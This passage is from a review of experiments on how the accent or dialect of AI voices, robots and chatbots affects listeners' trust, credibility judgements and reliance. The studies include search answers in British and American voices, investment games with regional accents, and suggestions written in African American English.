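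Both groups gave higher ratings to their own accent, as similarity-attraction predicts, but the preference was much stronger among the Americans. They rated American voices 0.98 points higher for competence, while the Swedes rated Swedish voices only 0.13 points higher. The preferences were closer for the value of the information, at 0.61 points among Americans and 0.39 among Swedes. All the tips were in English, a second language for the Swedish speakers, so Americans may have rated the Swedish speakers lower partly because they were harder to understand. The Swedish students had studied English for seven to nine years, so an American accent was familiar to them. Tips recorded in Swedish would have helped to separate the effect of similarity from that of fluency.

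The paper's title overstates its results. The students also rated how well the speakers knew the city, and they rated the locals higher. For Stockholm, Swedish speakers scored 7.86 and American speakers 7.14. For New York, American speakers scored 7.55 and Swedish speakers 6.91, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08). Listeners therefore recognised who was likely to know more, but still found tips from people like themselves more useful. Dahlbäck and colleagues suggest that this can be sensible, since a Swedish student visiting New York may care more about what another Swedish student enjoyed there than about what a New Yorker recommends. This explanation would not apply to the ibuprofen question, because the answer doesn't depend on taste.

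The voices were also recordings of people, and the students believed that real users of the site had left them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how listeners judge a voice they know to be a machine's.

Dahlbäck and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Nass with an online shop. Korean and white American listeners heard product descriptions and rated both the speaker and the product higher when the accent matched their own ethnic background. Dahlbäck and colleagues call the non-Korean accent American, but *The Role of Name, Origin, and Voice Accent* (Barfield, 2024) calls it Australian and reports Nass's suggestion that white Americans preferred it because Australian culture was closer to their own. If so, listeners may favour the accent that is less foreign to them even when neither voice has their own accent.

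### British and American voices reading search results

Gaiser and Utz (2023) tested whether search results are more convincing when spoken than when written. They gave people accurate and less accurate answers to search questions, either as text or in the voice of a smart speaker. People found the spoken answers more credible and distinguished less sharply between the accurate and less accurate ones. Gaiser and Utz used a German voice and did not report its accent, so their experiment concerns speech in general rather than accent.

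Pycha and Zellou (2024) adapted the design to compare accents. They wrote an accurate and a less accurate answer to each of eight questions. One accurate answer was that e-cigarettes are less harmful than ordinary cigarettes but still contain carcinogens. One less accurate answer was that smoking a hookah is much less risky than smoking cigarettes. Amazon's text-to-speech service, Polly, read the answers in four American and four British voices, two female and two male for each accent.

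Pycha and Zellou told 199 students at the University of California, Davis, all native speakers of American English, that they would hear results from a new smart-speaker app called SearchBot. Each student saw a question on the screen and heard one answer, once. They did this eight times, with a mixture of accents and of accurate and less accurate answers. They then gave eight ratings from 1 to 100, three about the information (accurate, believable, authentic) and five about the voice (accurate, believable, trustworthy, competent, biased).

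Students rated the accuracy of accurate answers the same in both accents, with an average of 70.0, but they rated less accurate answers slightly higher in British voices (61.9) than in American ones (58.2). In the statistical model, the gap between accurate and less accurate answers was 12.0 points in American voices and 8.1 in British voices, about a third smaller.

This pattern is worrying because an assistant's voice does most harm when it raises acceptance of wrong advice without raising acceptance of right advice. But the pattern appeared clearly in only one of the three ratings of the information. The gap in believability was also somewhat smaller in British voices, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in authenticity was 6.5 points in both accents.

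The students' ratings of the voices are harder to interpret. Pycha and Zellou found no significant effect of accent on any of the five ratings, yet the averages differed more between accents than those for the information did. British voices scored 4.9 points higher for trustworthiness when they gave accurate answers and 7.6 points higher when they gave less accurate ones. For competence, the differences were 5.2 and 6.9 points. These differences were probably not significant because there were so few voices. The analysis allowed for the fact that some voices are more pleasant or convincing than others, so a difference between accents had to stand out from the differences among individual voices, which is hard with four voices per accent. Eight voices are therefore too few to tell whether Americans regard British and American AI voices as equally competent.

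Chance could also explain the effects that were statistically significant. For each of eight ratings, Pycha and Zellou tested whether accent mattered by itself, in combination with accuracy, in combination with how often the listener used voice assistants, or in combination with both. Of these 32 tests, three were significant, all narrowly. If accent had no effect, one or two would be expected to be significant by chance. And because people who rate a statement as accurate usually also rate it as believable, a chance result on one rating makes a chance result on the other more likely. Pycha and Zellou conclude that credibility judgements "can be easily manipulated" by accent, which seems too strong for a shift of under four points out of 100.

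### Regular and occasional users

The two other significant effects involve how often the students used voice assistants, which is relevant to the disagreement between Nass and Reeves and their later critics. Of the 199 students, 82 used an assistant at least once a month and 117 rarely or never did. Those who rarely or never used one rated information as 3.7 points more accurate and 3.7 points more believable in a British voice than in an American one. Regular users rated the two accents about the same.

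Gambino, Fox and Ratan's theory predicts such a difference, since regular users should have dropped habits they learned from talking to people. Pycha and Zellou doubt this explanation because it isn't clear that Americans still believe British speakers more readily. The American listeners in Sarkis's study did not believe them more readily.

The students also sorted themselves into the two groups, so regular users may have differed from the others before they first spoke to an assistant. Regular users rated the voices about 4 points higher for trustworthiness in general, but it is as likely that trusting people use assistants more as that using assistants builds trust. A stronger test would give assistants to people who had never used one and play them both accents before and after several months of use. The survey also asked about products such as Siri, Alexa and Cortana, which people mostly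 used for short commands. People who now hold long spoken conversations with chatbots may develop other habits.

### Indian, Spanish and German accents

A British accent has high status in the United States, so an experiment with a less favoured accent should give a clearer test of whether people apply stereotypes to machines. In *Gender and accent stereotypes in communication with an intelligent virtual assistant*, Piercy, Montgomery-Vestecka and Lee (2025) had 270 students at two institutions use Siri with a male or female voice, in an American or Indian accent, for a social or a functional task. They then measured several dimensions of trust.

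Neither accent nor the voice's gender had much effect on its own. The type of task mattered more. Listeners rated reliability, understandability and their faith in the assistant higher for functional tasks. The effect of having an assistant of one's own gender did differ between the American and Indian voices. Such interactions need repeating before anyone relies on them, because a design with this many factors gives many chances to find one.

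The study was large enough for the small effect of accent to be informative. If about 135 students heard each accent, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a third of a standard deviation, which is less than half the competence penalty in Schulte's review of job interviews. Piercy and colleagues would therefore very probably have detected a penalty against an Indian-accented Siri as large as the one in job interviews. However, they measured trust, which may respond less to accent than perceived competence does.

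A Spanish accent fared worse in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (Jones and Zellou, 2024), in which 85 American students took lessons from a "TutorBot" that read out facts about relationships or computers. Some students heard American voices from Amazon Polly, and others heard two of its Castilian Spanish voices speaking English. Those who heard the Spanish accent rated the tutor as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful. The gaps work out at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, close to the penalty that accented human candidates face in job interviews, though the small sample makes the estimates imprecise. The tutor's likeability suffered less, and that difference was not significant. The accent therefore seems to have lowered ratings of the tutor's status more than ratings of its solidarity, as accents do for human speakers.

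The students remembered about as many facts from the Spanish-accented tutor as from the American-accented one, and they could read every fact on the screen while they listened. Trouble understanding the accent is therefore a less likely reason for the tutor's lower ratings. If the students learned as much from it but still thought it less helpful, their ratings are a poor guide to how useful it was.

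Obremski, Friedrich and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of mixed-cultural speech on the stereotypical perception*, of a virtual robot, played the same accent to two national groups. A cartoon robot in a meeting room gave a sales talk, in English, about software for managing computer networks. In one version it had a standard American voice. In the other it had a German Polly voice, which the researchers slowed down and adjusted by respelling words, such as "zis" for "this". After exclusions, 115 native speakers of English and 99 native speakers of German each watched one version. These are their average ratings from 1 to 5:

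| | English speakers, standard voice | English speakers, German accent | German speakers, standard voice | German speakers, German accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding | 3.71 | 2.83 | 3.58 | 2.73 |
| Competence | 3.61 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 2.54 |
| Credibility | 3.23 | 3.48 | 3.17 | 2.63 |

Both groups found the German accent harder to understand, by almost the same amount, but only the Germans thought the accented robot less competent and less credible. This counts against processing fluency as the main explanation, because difficulty understanding the robot should have lowered both groups' opinion of it. It counts even more against similarity-attraction, because the listeners who shared the accent were the ones who rated the robot lower.

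Stereotypes explain the English speakers' ratings better. Obremski and colleagues had expected the accent to suggest trustworthiness, in line with a common image of Germans, and English speakers did rate the robot slightly higher for credibility, by 0.25 points. This rise is less certain than it appears in the paper, because with groups of this size it would probably not be significant by itself. The firm result is that the two nationalities reacted differently.

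Obremski and colleagues suggest that the Germans reacted so badly because they may have heard the halting speech as a technical fault or as poor English. Germans know what a German accent in English sounds like, so they could probably tell that this one was wrong, whereas an American might accept it as German. The same problem may affect the tutor study, which also used voices designed for another language. The apparent penalty for a foreign accent in both studies could partly be a penalty for poor synthesis. Siri is a finished product, which might help explain why Piercy and colleagues found so little effect of accent when they tested it. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting another possibility, that accent bias weakens when a voice is clearly synthetic or already common in consumer technology.

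### Regional accents and dialects

Using a recorded human voice reduces the risk that software will distort an accent. For *Ick bin een Berlina* (2024), Kühne, Herbold and colleagues had one man record a short talk about a Picasso painting twice, in standard German and in the Berlin dialect. They dubbed the recordings onto a video of NAO, a small humanoid robot. This is close to a matched-guise test, except that each listener heard only one version. The Berlin dialect has working-class associations, so the researchers expected listeners to find the robot more trustworthy and competent when it spoke standard German.

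The 120 German speakers in the analysis, recruited through the University of Potsdam near Berlin, rated the two robots almost equally. On seven-point scales, the standard-speaking robot averaged 4.72 for trust and 3.83 for competence, compared with 4.59 and 3.78 for the dialect-speaking one, and neither difference was significant. Kühne and colleagues point out that the subject may have lowered the dialect-speaking robot's ratings, because people expect standard German more in a talk about art than in a chat about everyday life.

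Listeners who said they spoke the Berlin dialect well trusted the dialect-speaking robot more than other listeners did. Dialect skill explained about 7% of the variation in trust, which Kühne and colleagues interpret as similarity-attraction. The evidence for this is weak, because the link was no longer significant after controlling for age, gender, years in Berlin and the device people watched on. In that fuller analysis, dialect skill was linked almost as strongly to trust in the standard-speaking robot (a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the dialect-speaking robot, neither significant). People who speak the dialect well may just trust talking robots a little more, however the robots speak. How often listeners spoke the dialect did not reliably predict their trust.

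The listener's own speech plays a similar role in other German-language studies. Obremski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by members of their group in which people found a robot more competent when it spoke standard German than when it spoke a regional dialect. The more listeners spoke the dialect themselves, the higher they rated the dialect-speaking robot for competence, likeability and social skills. Kühne and colleagues cite this experiment as favouring dialect overall, but the group that ran it does not report the result that way. In another study, a hotel robot called Pepper used a text-to-speech plug-in to speak Franconian, a dialect of northern Bavaria. The dialect made no difference to how people felt about the robot. Dialect speakers were, if anything, slightly more negative, perhaps because they noticed the software's mistakes.

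These results suggest that sharing a listener's accent helps a machine voice only if it gets the accent right. Swedish students mildly preferred human speakers with Swedish accents, and Berliners who spoke dialect may have trusted a recording of a human speaking it slightly more. Germans who heard synthetic German accents or synthetic Franconian showed no such preference, and in one case showed the opposite. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question, but a researcher could test it directly by playing one group of dialect speakers a human recording of their dialect, a good synthetic copy and a poor one.

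Listeners can judge synthetic voices as they usually judge human ones, associating standard speech with status and dialect with solidarity. In an Austrian study that Obremski and colleagues summarise, listeners heard an invisible tour guide speak in a synthetic voice, using either standard Austrian or Viennese dialect. They rated the standard voice as more competent and intelligent, and the Viennese voice as more natural and relaxed. In another study, people found a virtual character more likeable when it spoke dialect than when it spoke standard German, and they used more dialect words when they talked to it.

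Results from Britain depend on what researchers ask. In a survey of more than 500 British people, 37% wanted a robot to speak Standard Southern British English, the accent of the newsreader voice in Leeds. Only about 4% chose the accent they had grown up with. Respondents chose from the names of accents, so they may have been reporting which accents have a good reputation. In *AI-ccent judgements*, Liu, Bradshaw and Chodroff (2026) instead played people 16 voices generated with tools from the company ElevenLabs, two male and two female in each of four accents: Yorkshire, standard southern British, general American and Southern American. Twenty British and 20 American listeners rated each voice from 1 to 6, knowing that all were AI-generated.

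Listeners rated Yorkshire voices the most trustworthy and standard southern British voices the most professional. These ratings suggest that the woman in Leeds, which is in Yorkshire, might trust a local voice more than the newsreader's but find the newsreader's more professional. Listeners heard the accents as socially different even though they had been told that the voices were artificial, as Soukup's argument for open-guise tests would predict. However, the study is small and still in progress, and it ranks the accents without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. It also had no group that believed the voices were human, so it can't show whether knowing that a voice is artificial weakens the stereotypes.

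### African American English in text and speech

Most of these studies change the accent but not the grammar. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) varied both for African American English, in which "She be working late" means that she regularly works late. Its speakers may hear it as the language of home and friends, but it has also long been stigmatized, so similarity predicts a more favorable reaction to a chatbot that uses it than status does.

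The researchers started with 100 written conversations between a user and someone in a role that chatbots often fill, such as a doctor, a teacher or a shop assistant. Three language models (Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) rewrote the chatbot's lines with a low, medium or high amount of African American English. Students who had grown up with African American English and used it often then rated the conversations, 12 of them in text and 8 in speech.

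In text, the standard English version was rated highest on every quality, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability to the role. Versions with more dialect generally got lower ratings. Those with the most dialect averaged more than three altered spellings per turn to suggest pronunciation, and Finch and colleagues think these came across as exaggerated and offensive. The models were supposed to write as a middle-aged African American woman, but raters commented that most of the results sounded like a young man. The low ratings may therefore reflect how these models imitated the sociolect more than how its speakers would react to a chatbot that used it well.

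Among the spoken versions, listeners gave the highest ratings to an African American voice with standard English wording. They rated it above a standard American voice reading the same words on measures including ease of communication, suitability to the role and similarity to themselves. A little dialect in the wording also raised ratings for warmth, similarity and willingness to engage, but a lot of dialect lowered most ratings again. So listeners welcomed the accent more than the dialect wording. The IBM team that developed a different African American voice heard similar wishes from African American colleagues, one of whom asked for representation but not "too much representation".

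The result for speech is promising, but only eight people took part, and there was only one voice for each accent. The software copied the African American voice from an interview clip and the standard voice from a collection of audiobook recordings. A voice copied from conversation may sound livelier than one copied from reading aloud, and prosody can affect trust by itself. The students also listened to other people's conversations instead of asking their own questions. Finch and colleagues add that users may favour standard English from chatbots simply because technology has always used it. Several people interviewed for *It's not a representation of me* said they had never heard an AI voice with their accent, so these reactions may change as more accents become available.

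### The accent that listeners hear

Finch and colleagues' raters agreed only slightly that the African American voice sounded like the woman it was meant to portray. The mismatch between a voice and its intended speaker can be much larger. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM built a synthetic voice meant to sound like an educated, professional African American woman. Seventeen African American employees helped choose the voice actor, who spent 16 hours in the studio. The voice read customer service sentences in standard English, so only its pronunciation and prosody could identify it as African American.

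The team then asked 300 people in the United States what race they thought the speaker was, in what was presented as a test of sound quality. Listeners identified the African American voice as White in 62% of ratings and as Black in only 27%. They identified a comparison voice, based on a White woman's recordings, as White in 85% of ratings. Answers also varied greatly by sentence: listeners identified the African American voice as Black in 84% of ratings for one sentence and 11% for another.

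A group of African American professionals, however, recognised the voice as African American. They suspected that other listeners expected African Americans to use slang or make grammatical mistakes, and so failed to recognise one who did neither. IBM had also trained the system on another 60 hours of recordings from four people who were not African American, to make the speech smoother, and this may have weakened the accent too much for listeners less familiar with it to recognise. In research that Pinhanez and colleagues cite, people identified the ethnicity of human speakers from a single sentence more than 75% of the time, but those speakers differed more in their speech.

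A rating experiment with this voice would not have measured most listeners' attitudes to African American speakers, because most of them thought they were hearing a White woman. Experimenters therefore need to ask people what accent they heard, as Obremski and colleagues did. In their study, 78% of those who heard the German voice recognised it as German, and nearly a third of those who heard the standard voice said it had an accent.

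Listeners identify a machine's background more easily when it gives them clues besides its accent. In a study by Barfield, a small robot called Misty II introduced itself to American participants with a name, place of origin and accent that were all Chinese, all Mexican or all American. Participants identified the intended ethnicity with high accuracy, especially when it was American. Since the three clues always came together, the experiment can't show how much the accent contributed. Other research suggests that people may respond to a robot's background even without hearing an accent. In a study by Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt, Germans preferred a robot when they learned that it was German than when they learned that it was Turkish. An assistant with an accent, a name and a backstory may therefore activate stereotypes more strongly than one with only an accent.

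Accent can also affect how robotic a voice sounds. Barfield describes a study by Tamagawa and colleagues in which a robot spoke with British, American and New Zealand accents. Listeners thought the American accent sounded more "robotic" than the New Zealand one, and they preferred the British accent to the American one. They may have associated American speech with devices, or the American voice may have been synthesized less well.

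### From ratings to decisions

| Study | Voices compared | Listeners | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlbäck and colleagues | Human recordings, American and Swedish | 96 American and Swedish students | Each group preferred its own accent, Americans much more strongly |
| Obremski and colleagues | Synthetic, standard and German-accented English | 214 English and German speakers in the analysis | Only Germans rated the German accent as less competent |
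| Kühne and colleagues | Human recordings, standard German and Berlin dialect | 120 German speakers | No overall difference in trust or competence |
| Pycha and Zellou | Synthetic, American and British | 199 American students | Less accurate answers seemed slightly more accurate in British voices |
| Jones and Zellou | Synthetic, American and Spanish-accented | 85 American students | Spanish-accented tutor seemed less competent, but students remembered as much |
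| Piercy and colleagues | Siri, American and Indian | 270 students | Little effect of accent alone on trust |
| Finch and colleagues | Synthetic, standard American and African American | 8 speakers of African American English for speech, 12 for text | Accent raised ratings in speech; heavy dialect lowered them |
| Liu and colleagues | Synthetic, two British and two American accents | 40 British and American listeners | Yorkshire most trustworthy, southern standard most professional |

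Ratings can separate reactions that a single decision would mix together. If the woman in Leeds ignores a voice's advice, researchers can't tell from that choice alone whether she found the voice ill-informed, unfriendly or hard to understand, but they can if she rates it on each quality. Ratings also let researchers test explanations against each other, as when English and German speakers had equal trouble with an accent but only one group thought less of the robot.

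Ratings can't show how accurate an answer must seem before a listener acts on it. Suppose that listeners acted on any answer whose accuracy they rated above 50 out of 100. If Pycha and Zellou's ratings followed a normal curve, listeners would act on about 84% of the accurate answers in either accent, and on about 62% of the less accurate answers in an American voice and 68% in a British one. If they acted only on answers they rated above 80, they would act on about 20% of the less accurate answers in the American voice and 24% in the British one. The same difference in ratings would thus lead to six extra mistakes per hundred less accurate answers at the lower threshold, four at the higher one, and none if listeners always checked with a pharmacist.

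People may also set a different threshold for trust when a mistake could hurt them. A student who earns course credit by rating a stranger's claim about hookahs loses nothing by being generous, but someone deciding whether to take a tablet may focus more on the words and less on the accent. If they are in pain and in a hurry, though, they may rely on the voice more. Kühne and colleagues recommend measuring trust in robots by whether people follow the robots' advice or hand tasks over to them. This requires an experiment in which listeners make a decision and have something to lose.

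## Experiments that measure whether people act on what an accented AI says

To test whether an accent changes what people do, researchers have used the investment game, an economics experiment on trust between strangers. A player receives some money and decides how much to hand to a partner. The experimenter triples that sum, and the partner chooses how much to give back. If the player hands over £4, the partner receives £12. The partner can return £8, which leaves both £4 better off, or keep it all. The sum players hand over measures their trust, and repeated rounds with the same partner show how that trust changes as they learn how the partner behaves.

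### Standard and regional accents in the investment game

In *Trust in artificial voices* (2018), Torre, Goslin and colleagues had people play this game with a talking computer agent. In the first experiment, 44 native speakers of British English each played two games of 20 rounds, with £8 to invest in every round. Before each decision they heard the agent speak one sentence, nearly always about strategy in the game. The agent had either a standard southern British accent, like the newsreader voice in Leeds, or a Liverpool accent, which earlier research had linked with low trust. In some games the agent was "generous" and always returned more than the player had invested, and in others it was "mean" and always returned less.

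The voices were recordings of people, with one man for each accent. A second experiment compared the southern accent with a Birmingham one. Two women recorded each accent, and the analysis covered 108 players. The table gives the average investment per round, out of £8.

| Agent's accent | Generous agent | Mean agent |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: southern standard | £6.34 | £2.14 |
| Experiment 1: Liverpool | £5.30 | £3.06 |
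| Experiment 2: southern standard | £5.81 | £3.05 |
| Experiment 2: Birmingham | £5.46 | £3.56 |

The agent's behaviour affected investments far more than its accent did. In the first experiment, players invested about £3.20 more with a generous agent than with a mean one, while the accent changed investments by about £1. In the second, the agent's behaviour changed investments by £2.32, while its accent changed them by 35p when the agent was generous and 51p when it was mean.

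Accent made little difference to how much players invested overall. Averaged over generous and mean agents, they invested £4.24 with the southern voice and £4.18 with the Liverpool one, and in the second experiment the Birmingham voices came out 8p ahead. But players distinguished more sharply between generous and mean agents when the voice was southern. They gave the generous agent £4.20 more than the mean one with the southern voice, compared with £2.24 more with the Liverpool voice.

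A mean agent always returned less than it received, so the best investment was nothing, and any money players kept handing over was overreliance. They handed over more to mean agents with regional accents than to those with the prestige accent. With a generous agent, the best investment was the full £8, and players missed more of the available profit when the agent had a regional accent. The difference between accents therefore seems to lie more in how well players told generous agents from mean ones than in how much they trusted overall. American students showed the opposite pattern when they heard search results in British voices, distinguishing slightly less well between accurate and less accurate answers.

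Players also saw the result of every decision within seconds. If the woman in Leeds takes ibuprofen on bad advice, she may never find out that it made her blood-pressure tablets work less well. She is more like a player in the first round, who had only the voice to judge by.

### The congruency effect

Torre and colleagues explain the pattern as a "congruency effect", in which trust depends on whether the agent behaves as the listener's first impression led them to expect. Players may start out trusting the southern voice more. If the agent is generous, their trust holds, but if it is mean, they feel deceived and punish it by investing very little. They may expect less of the Liverpool voice, so they stay suspicious when it is generous and react less strongly when it is mean. The researchers compare this to a memory experiment in which people best remembered the lenders who looked trustworthy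 but charged high interest. They suggest that a satnav with a trustworthy voice might annoy drivers more when it sends them the wrong way. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* cites similar findings that highly human-like accents raised users' expectations and lowered their trust when the system fell short.

The first experiment used one speaker per accent, so it can't separate the effect of accent from that of the speaker's individual voice, which is the usual weakness of a verbal-guise test. The second experiment partly addresses this problem, because the same crossover appeared with four other speakers. But the gap shrank by about two-thirds with generous agents and by almost half with mean ones. The experiments also differed in the regional accent and the speakers' sex, so it is unclear how much of the original gap came from the two men's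 individual voices. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between players and between sentences, but not between speakers, and only two women provided the Birmingham accent.

The explanation also depends on first impressions that the researchers inferred from earlier surveys. If the explanation is right, players should invest more with the southern voice in the first round, before the agent has returned anything, and that lead should reverse only when the agent turns out to be mean. Players might instead learn faster about a partner whose speech they find easier to follow. They would then invest equally in both accents at the start, and the gap between their investments in generous and mean agents would gradually grow larger with the southern accent. Averages over 20 rounds look the same under both explanations.

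In a third experiment, 120 players invested with NAO, the robot from the Berlin dialect study. It spoke either in a woman's recorded voice or in a version of that voice that the researchers had made monotonous and mechanical. When the robot was generous, players tended to invest more with the mechanical voice, though the difference just missed significance (p = 0.068). When it was mean, they invested more with the natural voice, but only in the second half of the game. Torre and colleagues interpret this as another congruency effect, which requires the mechanical voice to have made the better first impression. That is possible for a robot, but the same theory could have explained the opposite results by assuming that the natural voice made the better impression.

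The agent's sentences may have contributed too. Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*, point out that the sentences included promises to return more money. A mean agent breaks such promises, so players may have been reacting to the lie as well as to the voice. Knight's team, which included Torre, removed the promises and the regional accents. They had one southern English man record short phrases such as "Hello, get ready" in a cheerful and a neutral tone. In a pilot test, listeners rated the cheerful version 5.29 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the neutral one 4.17.

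That difference in ratings hardly affected how much people invested. Eighty people played 20 rounds each, with 10 units to invest per round. With a generous partner, they invested an average of 7.68 units when the voice was cheerful and 7.61 when it was neutral. With a mean partner, they invested 4.00 and 4.46 units respectively. Knight and colleagues found no significant effect of the voice at any stage, although their result for the first round, 6.15 units against 5.70, was inconclusive.

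The experiment was small, with 20 people for each combination of voice and conduct. Given how much players varied, it had roughly an even chance of detecting a crossover as large, relative to the stake, as the one for the Liverpool accent, and about one chance in seven of detecting one as small as Birmingham's. It therefore can't rule out a modest effect. It does show that people can rate a voice more than a point higher for trustworthiness without any clear change in how much money they trust it with. In a doctoral thesis on these games, *The impact of voice on trust attributions*, Torre (2017) likewise warns that first impressions of a voice may not predict later trust.

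### Robots that speak standard Arabic or a dialect

Torre and colleagues also see support for the congruency effect in a study of Arabic-speaking robots. *Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech* (Andrist, Ziadee and colleagues, 2015) compared robots that spoke Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and schooling, with robots that spoke the local dialect. The study also varied how much practical knowledge the robots expressed and how skilfully they spoke. A robot with more rhetorical skill might mention how many visitors it sends to a museum, while a less skilled one would say only that many people go there.

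A robot's knowledge and rhetorical skill mattered most when it spoke dialect. According to Torre and colleagues' summary, listeners found knowledgeable robots more credible in dialect and robots with little knowledge more credible in the standard variety.

This is less like the British result than it seems. The British agent's conduct mattered most when it spoke in the standard accent, whereas what the Arabic-speaking robots said mattered most when they spoke in dialect. Congruency could explain the Arabic result only if listeners expected the dialect speaker to know more, which would be strange when formal Arabic is the language of education. A simpler explanation is that formal Arabic gave a robot some authority whatever it said, while a dialect-speaking robot's credibility depended on its content. If so, the standard variety would add most to a speaker's credibility when the speaker is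 badly informed, which is when it could do harm. But the study had only 32 participants, so both the pattern and its explanation need testing on many more people.

Accent can also affect how much people tell a machine. In *What's in an accent?* (2019), virtual agents with American or Swedish accents interviewed people from both countries. Americans spoke more to the American-accented agent, found it more sociable and felt they had given it more honest answers. Swedes reported the same feelings about the Swedish-accented agent. Revealing personal information carries a risk, so people who do it are acting on trust, but they don't have to believe anything the agent says.

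### Suggestions in African American English and Queer slang

If people open up to a machine that sounds like them, they might also rely more on one that uses their own variety of a language. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) expected this and tested it with written text. They recruited 498 Black Americans who often used African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who often used Queer slang, much of which comes from drag culture and African American English.

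Each participant watched two short videos made to show how much viewers overlook. After each video, they answered ten hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An agent suggested an answer to each question, in standard English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. For example, "Of course, I think it's" became "Fa sho, I feel like it's" in African American English, and "Yes! I would lean it's" became "Yasss queen! I would lean it's" in Queer slang.

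The agent's suggestion stopped before it reached an answer. Participants then chose whether to use the agent's response or work out the answer themselves. The researchers told them they would gain points for relying on the agent when it was right and lose points for relying on it when it was wrong, but never calculated a score. The researchers had prepared the phrases in advance with GPT-4 instead of having participants talk to a live chatbot, and kept only those that at least four out of five outside raters matched to the intended language variety.

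The statistical analysis covered the 399 speakers of African American English and 406 users of Queer slang who had clearly noticed the difference between the agents. In the table, a positive d means the result favoured standard English, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang users |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions in standard English | 72.0% | 71.2% |
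| Accepted suggestions in own variety | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Reliance (d) | 0.12* | 0.08 |
| Trust (d) | 0.19* | −0.03 |
| Satisfaction (d) | 0.20* | 0.07 |
| Less frustration (d) | 0.21* | 0.25* |
| Sense of a social presence (d) | −0.05 | −0.23* |
| Preferred the standard English agent | 70% (d = 0.44*) | 50% (d = 0.01) |

Speakers of African American English accepted slightly more suggestions in standard English, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The gap was 3.5 percentage points, or one extra acceptance in about 28 questions. Users of Queer slang showed a gap of 2.5 points in the same direction, which was not significant. The two gaps are too close to show that the groups relied on the agents differently, although the groups clearly differed in which agent they liked. The slang users were evenly split in which agent they preferred, and felt more as if they were dealing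 with someone when the agent used slang.

Opinions again predicted behaviour poorly. Seven in ten speakers of African American English preferred the standard agent, yet as a group they accepted its suggestions only a little more often. Trust ratings correlated with acceptance at 0.26 to 0.39, depending on the group and the agent, so they accounted for about 7% to 16% of the variation in how often people accepted suggestions.

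Some of the effect on reliance may have come from changes in meaning. In the African American English version, "I'm fairly certain it's" became "kinda certain it's", which sounds less sure. "I'd be happy to help you with that, I believe it's" became "I'm wit it, think it's", which is also somewhat less polite. In the slang version, the researchers changed the greetings but kept the expressions of confidence word for word. Readers of African American English may have rejected a few more suggestions because the agent seemed less certain, which could help explain why the gap was a little larger in their group.

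The analysis excluded anyone who thought the standard agent used the variety even sometimes, or who didn't think the other agent "definitely" used it. The remaining participants were those who found the dialect or slang most conspicuous, and they may have been more likely to find it overdone. One participant wrote that an agent using African American English "sounds like a joke and not natural". Others thought it mocked Black culture, or objected to AI using the variety at all, particularly if the programmers weren't Black. But some found it relatable and fun.

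Several participants said the standard agent sounded like a normal AI, which suggests they had learned from existing products to expect an AI to sound that way. Nearly four in five of the African American English speakers in the analysis used language models at least once a week, so they had plenty of opportunity to form that expectation.

None of this shows how people would react to an African American accent. In the small study by Finch and colleagues, listeners liked an African American voice that read standard English but disliked heavy dialect in the wording. Basoah and colleagues tested only wording, including respellings such as "fa sho" that can look like caricature on a screen. A voice could use the same pronunciation less noticeably.

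The experiment measured a decision close to deference. It didn't measure overreliance, because suggestions without answers can't be right or wrong. The researchers left out the answers on purpose, so that participants would react to the language and not to how plausible an answer seemed. If we assume that participants would have accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the bias measure c is −0.58 for standard English and −0.48 for African American English. This small difference would probably change if participants could see and judge the answers. Basoah and colleagues recommend a follow-up with answers of varying accuracy.

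### Spoken forecasts for icy roads

In *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024), by Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, participants read a forecast of the night's lowest temperature or heard it in synthetic speech, then decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 from a fictional budget of $12,000, while leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $3,000. The best policy was therefore to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. Participants made 12 decisions without learning the outcome of any, and earned five cents for every $1,000 left at the end.

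In the main experiment, 218 people in the United States received the forecast as a chart, as text, or as speech in one of six American voices made with Microsoft's text-to-speech service. The text and speech had the same wording, and both came with a chart with the temperature scale removed, so that people had to use the words.

People who heard the forecast made poorer decisions than those who saw the full chart or read the text, and more often left roads unsalted when the risk of ice was high. Yet they were more confident in their decisions than people who read the same words (85.5% against 82.4%). They probably made poorer decisions because speech is harder to remember. The recording lasted about 30 seconds and contained several temperatures, and most listeners played it only once. Decision quality did not differ significantly between the six voices. When an assistant gives people figures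 to act on, whether it speaks may therefore affect their decisions more than which voice it uses.

Stokes and colleagues then ran a follow-up with seven more voices: a child's voice, plus a male and a female voice for each of the British, Indian and Kenyan accents. They analysed data from 90 people, about 13 per voice, and compared them with listeners who heard American voices in the main experiment. They treated the results as exploratory and did no significance tests.

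Participants' risky decisions showed no clear pattern by accent, but their trust ratings did. These ratings averaged scores for how clear, accurate and useful the forecast was. Both Indian voices and the Kenyan woman's voice scored lower than the American and British voices, but the Kenyan man's voice did not. His voice was the fastest in the study, and fast speakers often seem more credible. Each accent had only one male and one female voice, so the effects of accent can't be separated from those of the individual voices.

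Unfamiliarity doesn't easily explain the low ratings of the Indian voices. Listeners recognised the Indian accent about as often as the British one (79% and 75%), and 38% had personal experience of someone with each accent. Status stereotypes and clarity, which made up a third of the trust score, are both possible explanations.

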